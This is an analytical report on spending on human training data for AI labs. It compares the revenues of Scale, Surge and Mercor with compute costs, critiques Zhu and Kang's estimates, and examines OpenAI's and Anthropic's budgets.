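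Surge is larger but more secretive. Nguyen (2025) reports in *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* that Forbes put its 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion. Contrary Research found no later figure from the company. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives $1.4 billion for 2025 without citing a source, so that figure is the weakest in the table.

| Vendor | 2024 revenue | 2025 revenue | Growth |
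|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $870 million | Just under $1 billion | About 14% |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion (uncertain) | About 17% |
| Mercor | $10 million | $361 million | 36-fold |
| **All three** | **$2.08 billion** | **About $2.75 billion** | **About 32%** |

Mercor's revenue grew 36-fold in 2025, while the three companies' combined revenue grew by about a third. Using Moreau's figure, Mercor accounts for roughly half of the combined increase. If Surge's revenue did not grow at all, the combined increase was about 23 percent, and Mercor accounts for three quarters of it.

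The three-company total probably understates the market's growth because it leaves out newer sellers. Handshake, a college recruiting platform, began selling AI training data in 2025, and Contrary Research reports that this business reached $1 billion in gross annualized revenue in 2026. Another recruiter of experts, micro1, grew from $100 million to $500 million in annualized revenue in the eight months to August 2026. Mercor's revenue doubled over a few months in 2026. These vendors could not all have grown this fast by taking work from one another, so labs' total spending very likely rose sharply in 2026, though the evidence for such a jump in 2025 is weaker.

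Forecasts have been unreliable in this market. Wang told Fortune (2024) that Scale's annual recurring revenue would reach $1.4 billion by the end of 2024. Documents that The Information saw show revenue of about $870 million for the year, roughly 15 percent below the company's target. Bloomberg reported that Scale then expected $2 billion in revenue for 2025. Scale took in about half that.

### Zhu and Kang's comparison with compute

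*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, a 2025 blog post by Zhu and Kang, estimates how market-wide spending on human data compares with the cost of compute. For human data, they added up the estimated 2024 revenues of large labeling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. For compute, they added up the publicly reported costs of training leading models released that year, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2. The labeling total was about 3.1 times the compute total.

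Their compute figure is a marginal cost that covers only the final training run. They state in a footnote that it excludes data center construction and the research that comes before training, such as experiments on smaller models. Labs also spend money on runs that fail or are abandoned. Labeling revenue, by contrast, covers everything the vendors sold in 2024, including data for experiments and for models released later.

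The labeling total also includes customers whose models are missing from the compute total. Google bought from both Scale and Surge, but Gemini is not among the six models that Zhu and Kang name. Scale's customers have included General Motors and the Pentagon. The six largest Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American labeling companies, according to Contrary Research, but DeepSeek-V3 is the only Chinese model among the six. Vendor revenue also understates labeling spending in one respect, because it excludes labeling that labs do themselves. Cohere, a Canadian developer and one of Surge's first customers, moved its labeling in-house in 2023.

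Whether labeling cost more than compute depends heavily on counting only final training runs, as a rough calculation shows. The three vendors in the table had combined revenue of $2.08 billion in 2024. If Zhu and Kang used a similar total, their compute figure was about $670 million for the year's leading models. Labeling would exceed the labs' total compute spending on model development only if final runs made up at least a third of that spending. OpenAI alone spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, according to audited accounts described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. That sum includes salaries as well as compute, but it is more than eleven times the $670 million.

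Zhu and Kang add two case studies in which the developers published their training costs. Training MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 training examples. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, took $360 of compute and 600 examples, which Zhu and Kang value at $60,000, or about 167 times the cost of the compute.

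Zhu and Kang correctly point out that data would still cost more than training if their prices were ten times too high. The two costs would be equal only at about $3.60 per example for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. But the $100 per example is what a person's work might cost, and a developer can avoid paying it by generating examples with another model, as Zhu and Kang mention for MiniMax-M1. The case studies show that expert-written examples can easily cost more than a small training run, but they are not evidence of what anyone paid.

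*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what the training text of 64 models would have cost if developers had paid people to write it. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 300 times the cost of the training run. Developers almost never pay for training text this way, so these estimates cannot be compared with Mercor's revenue.

### The 88-fold growth figure

Zhu and Kang also estimate that labeling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute the growth in labeling costs largely to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annualized revenue faster than any other company, and they do not expect such growth to continue.

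The factor cannot describe the growth of total spending. If labeling cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024, the two growth factors imply that in 2023 it cost

3.1 × 1.3 / 88 ≈ 0.046

times as much, or less than 5 percent. In dollars, a 2024 total of $2.08 billion divided by 88 leaves about $24 million for every vendor in 2023. Scale alone took in far more than that. Its sales nearly quadrupled to almost $400 million in the first half of 2024, The Information reported, so they were about $100 million in the first half of 2023.

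Even if that $100 million had been the whole industry's revenue for 2023, the total would have grown 21-fold. The true factor must be much smaller. Wang told Fortune that Scale's revenue was growing 200 percent a year, which means tripling, so dividing $870 million by three gives $290 million for 2023. On that estimate, the three vendors' total grew at most sevenfold, and less once 2023 revenue is added for Surge, which already had OpenAI and Anthropic as customers by then.

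Mercor was also too small to have pushed the total up. Its 2024 revenue of $10 million was about half a percent of the three vendors' combined revenue. Its share would be about 5 percent at $100 million in annualized revenue, but Mercor did not reach that rate until March 2025.

Zhu and Kang do not explain how they calculated the 88. They may have averaged the vendors' growth factors instead of dividing one year's total by the other's, which would let a small company dominate the result. But the known figures don't produce 88 that way either. If Mercor grew 100-fold and three other vendors each tripled, the average would be about 27. Mercor would have had to grow about 343-fold for the average to reach 88. Whatever the method was, the number should not be used as the growth rate of labs' spending on human data.

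### OpenAI's spending

OpenAI expected to spend more than $9 billion on training in 2025 and as much as $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. All model makers together paid Mercor roughly $330 million in 2025, less than 4 percent of OpenAI's expected training spending that year.

OpenAI's actual research and development cost for 2025 was $19.18 billion, according to audited accounts that Zitron describes. Of this, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, probably for training compute, Zitron thinks. Scale, Surge and Mercor's combined 2025 revenue was about a quarter of the Microsoft payment. So even if OpenAI had been the only customer of all three vendors, it would have spent far more on compute than on their data. This reverses Zhu and Kang's result, which counts only the compute used in final training runs.

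OpenAI's plans for data spending have changed a lot. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast of $500 million for training data "this year", falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The forecast was probably made in 2024, not 2025 as PC Gamer assumes, because it puts OpenAI's revenue at about $4 billion. Actual revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025.

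By contrast, OpenAI later planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030 on experts and on reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise, according to ForkLog's *Office AI*, which retells a report in The Information. The plan probably dates from September 2025, when, according to Barber and Denain, The Information reported similar discussions at Anthropic.

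The two forecasts may count different things. "Training data" could include licenses for published text, and the later figure covers software as well as people. But different definitions alone can't explain why one forecast falls to $200 million and the other rises to $8 billion. OpenAI most likely came to expect much more from expert work than it had a year earlier.

A budget of $1 billion in 2025 would be about 9 percent of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development. The known revenue of OpenAI's suppliers does not easily account for that much. If OpenAI had been the only model maker buying from Mercor, it would have paid about $330 million. Contrary Research puts annualized revenue at Turing, another supplier, at about $300 million. Even if all of that had come from OpenAI too, it would still have needed to spend nearly $400 million elsewhere, in a year when it dropped Surge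 and was leaving Scale. OpenAI may have paid many smaller suppliers and its own contractors, or it may have spent less than it planned.

Higher spending would not necessarily buy proportionally more work, because hourly rates may also rise. According to ForkLog, Labelbox told The Information that about 20 percent of its contractors earned over $90 an hour, and that it expected rates for top experts to reach $150 to $250 within eighteen months.

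Data would remain a small part of OpenAI's costs even under the later plan. In early 2026, The Decoder reported that the company expected to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030. Spending $8 billion on experts and environments every year from 2026 to 2030 would total $40 billion, about 6 percent of that amount.

### Anthropic's filing and the wider market

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for a planned share offering, lists $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). All model makers together paid Mercor $559 million in the same six months, about 6 percent of Anthropic's expense. The comparison is uneven because Anthropic's figure presumably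 includes serving customers as well as training.

EconoTimes does not report spending on data or contractors separately, but its figures set a loose upper limit. Revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million imply operating costs of about $16.98 billion, which leaves $8.03 billion for everything besides compute and infrastructure. That remainder presumably includes payments to data vendors, along with salaries and marketing.

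Barber and Denain write that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments in the year after September 2025. If it spent $1 billion evenly over twelve months, it would spend $500 million in half a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of its compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026.

Turing's chief executive gives a higher estimate, saying that AI companies spend 10 to 20 percent as much on data as on compute. Contrary Research warns that he sells data services, but uses his estimate to value the market at $35 billion to $70 billion. It starts with the nearly $700 billion of capital spending by the largest American cloud companies in 2026, assumes half of it goes to compute, and takes 10 to 20 percent of that half. The result is probably much too high, because much of that spending pays for data centers that run models for customers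 or do other work unrelated to training. The latest known revenues of Mercor, Handshake, micro1, Turing, Scale and Surge total only about $6 billion a year.

None of these figures separates safety training from other work, such as coding tasks and legal rubrics, although vendors sell both. According to Contrary Research, documents that leaked from Surge in July 2025 included guidelines for its workers on training chatbots to handle medical advice, violence and hate speech. Surge also sells red-teaming, in which people try to make a model break its safety rules. Some work may serve both purposes. A physician's rubric that trains a model to recognize a heart attack, for example, makes the model both more useful and less dangerous. The totals therefore don't show whether any increase in labs' spending on human data included more spending on safety.
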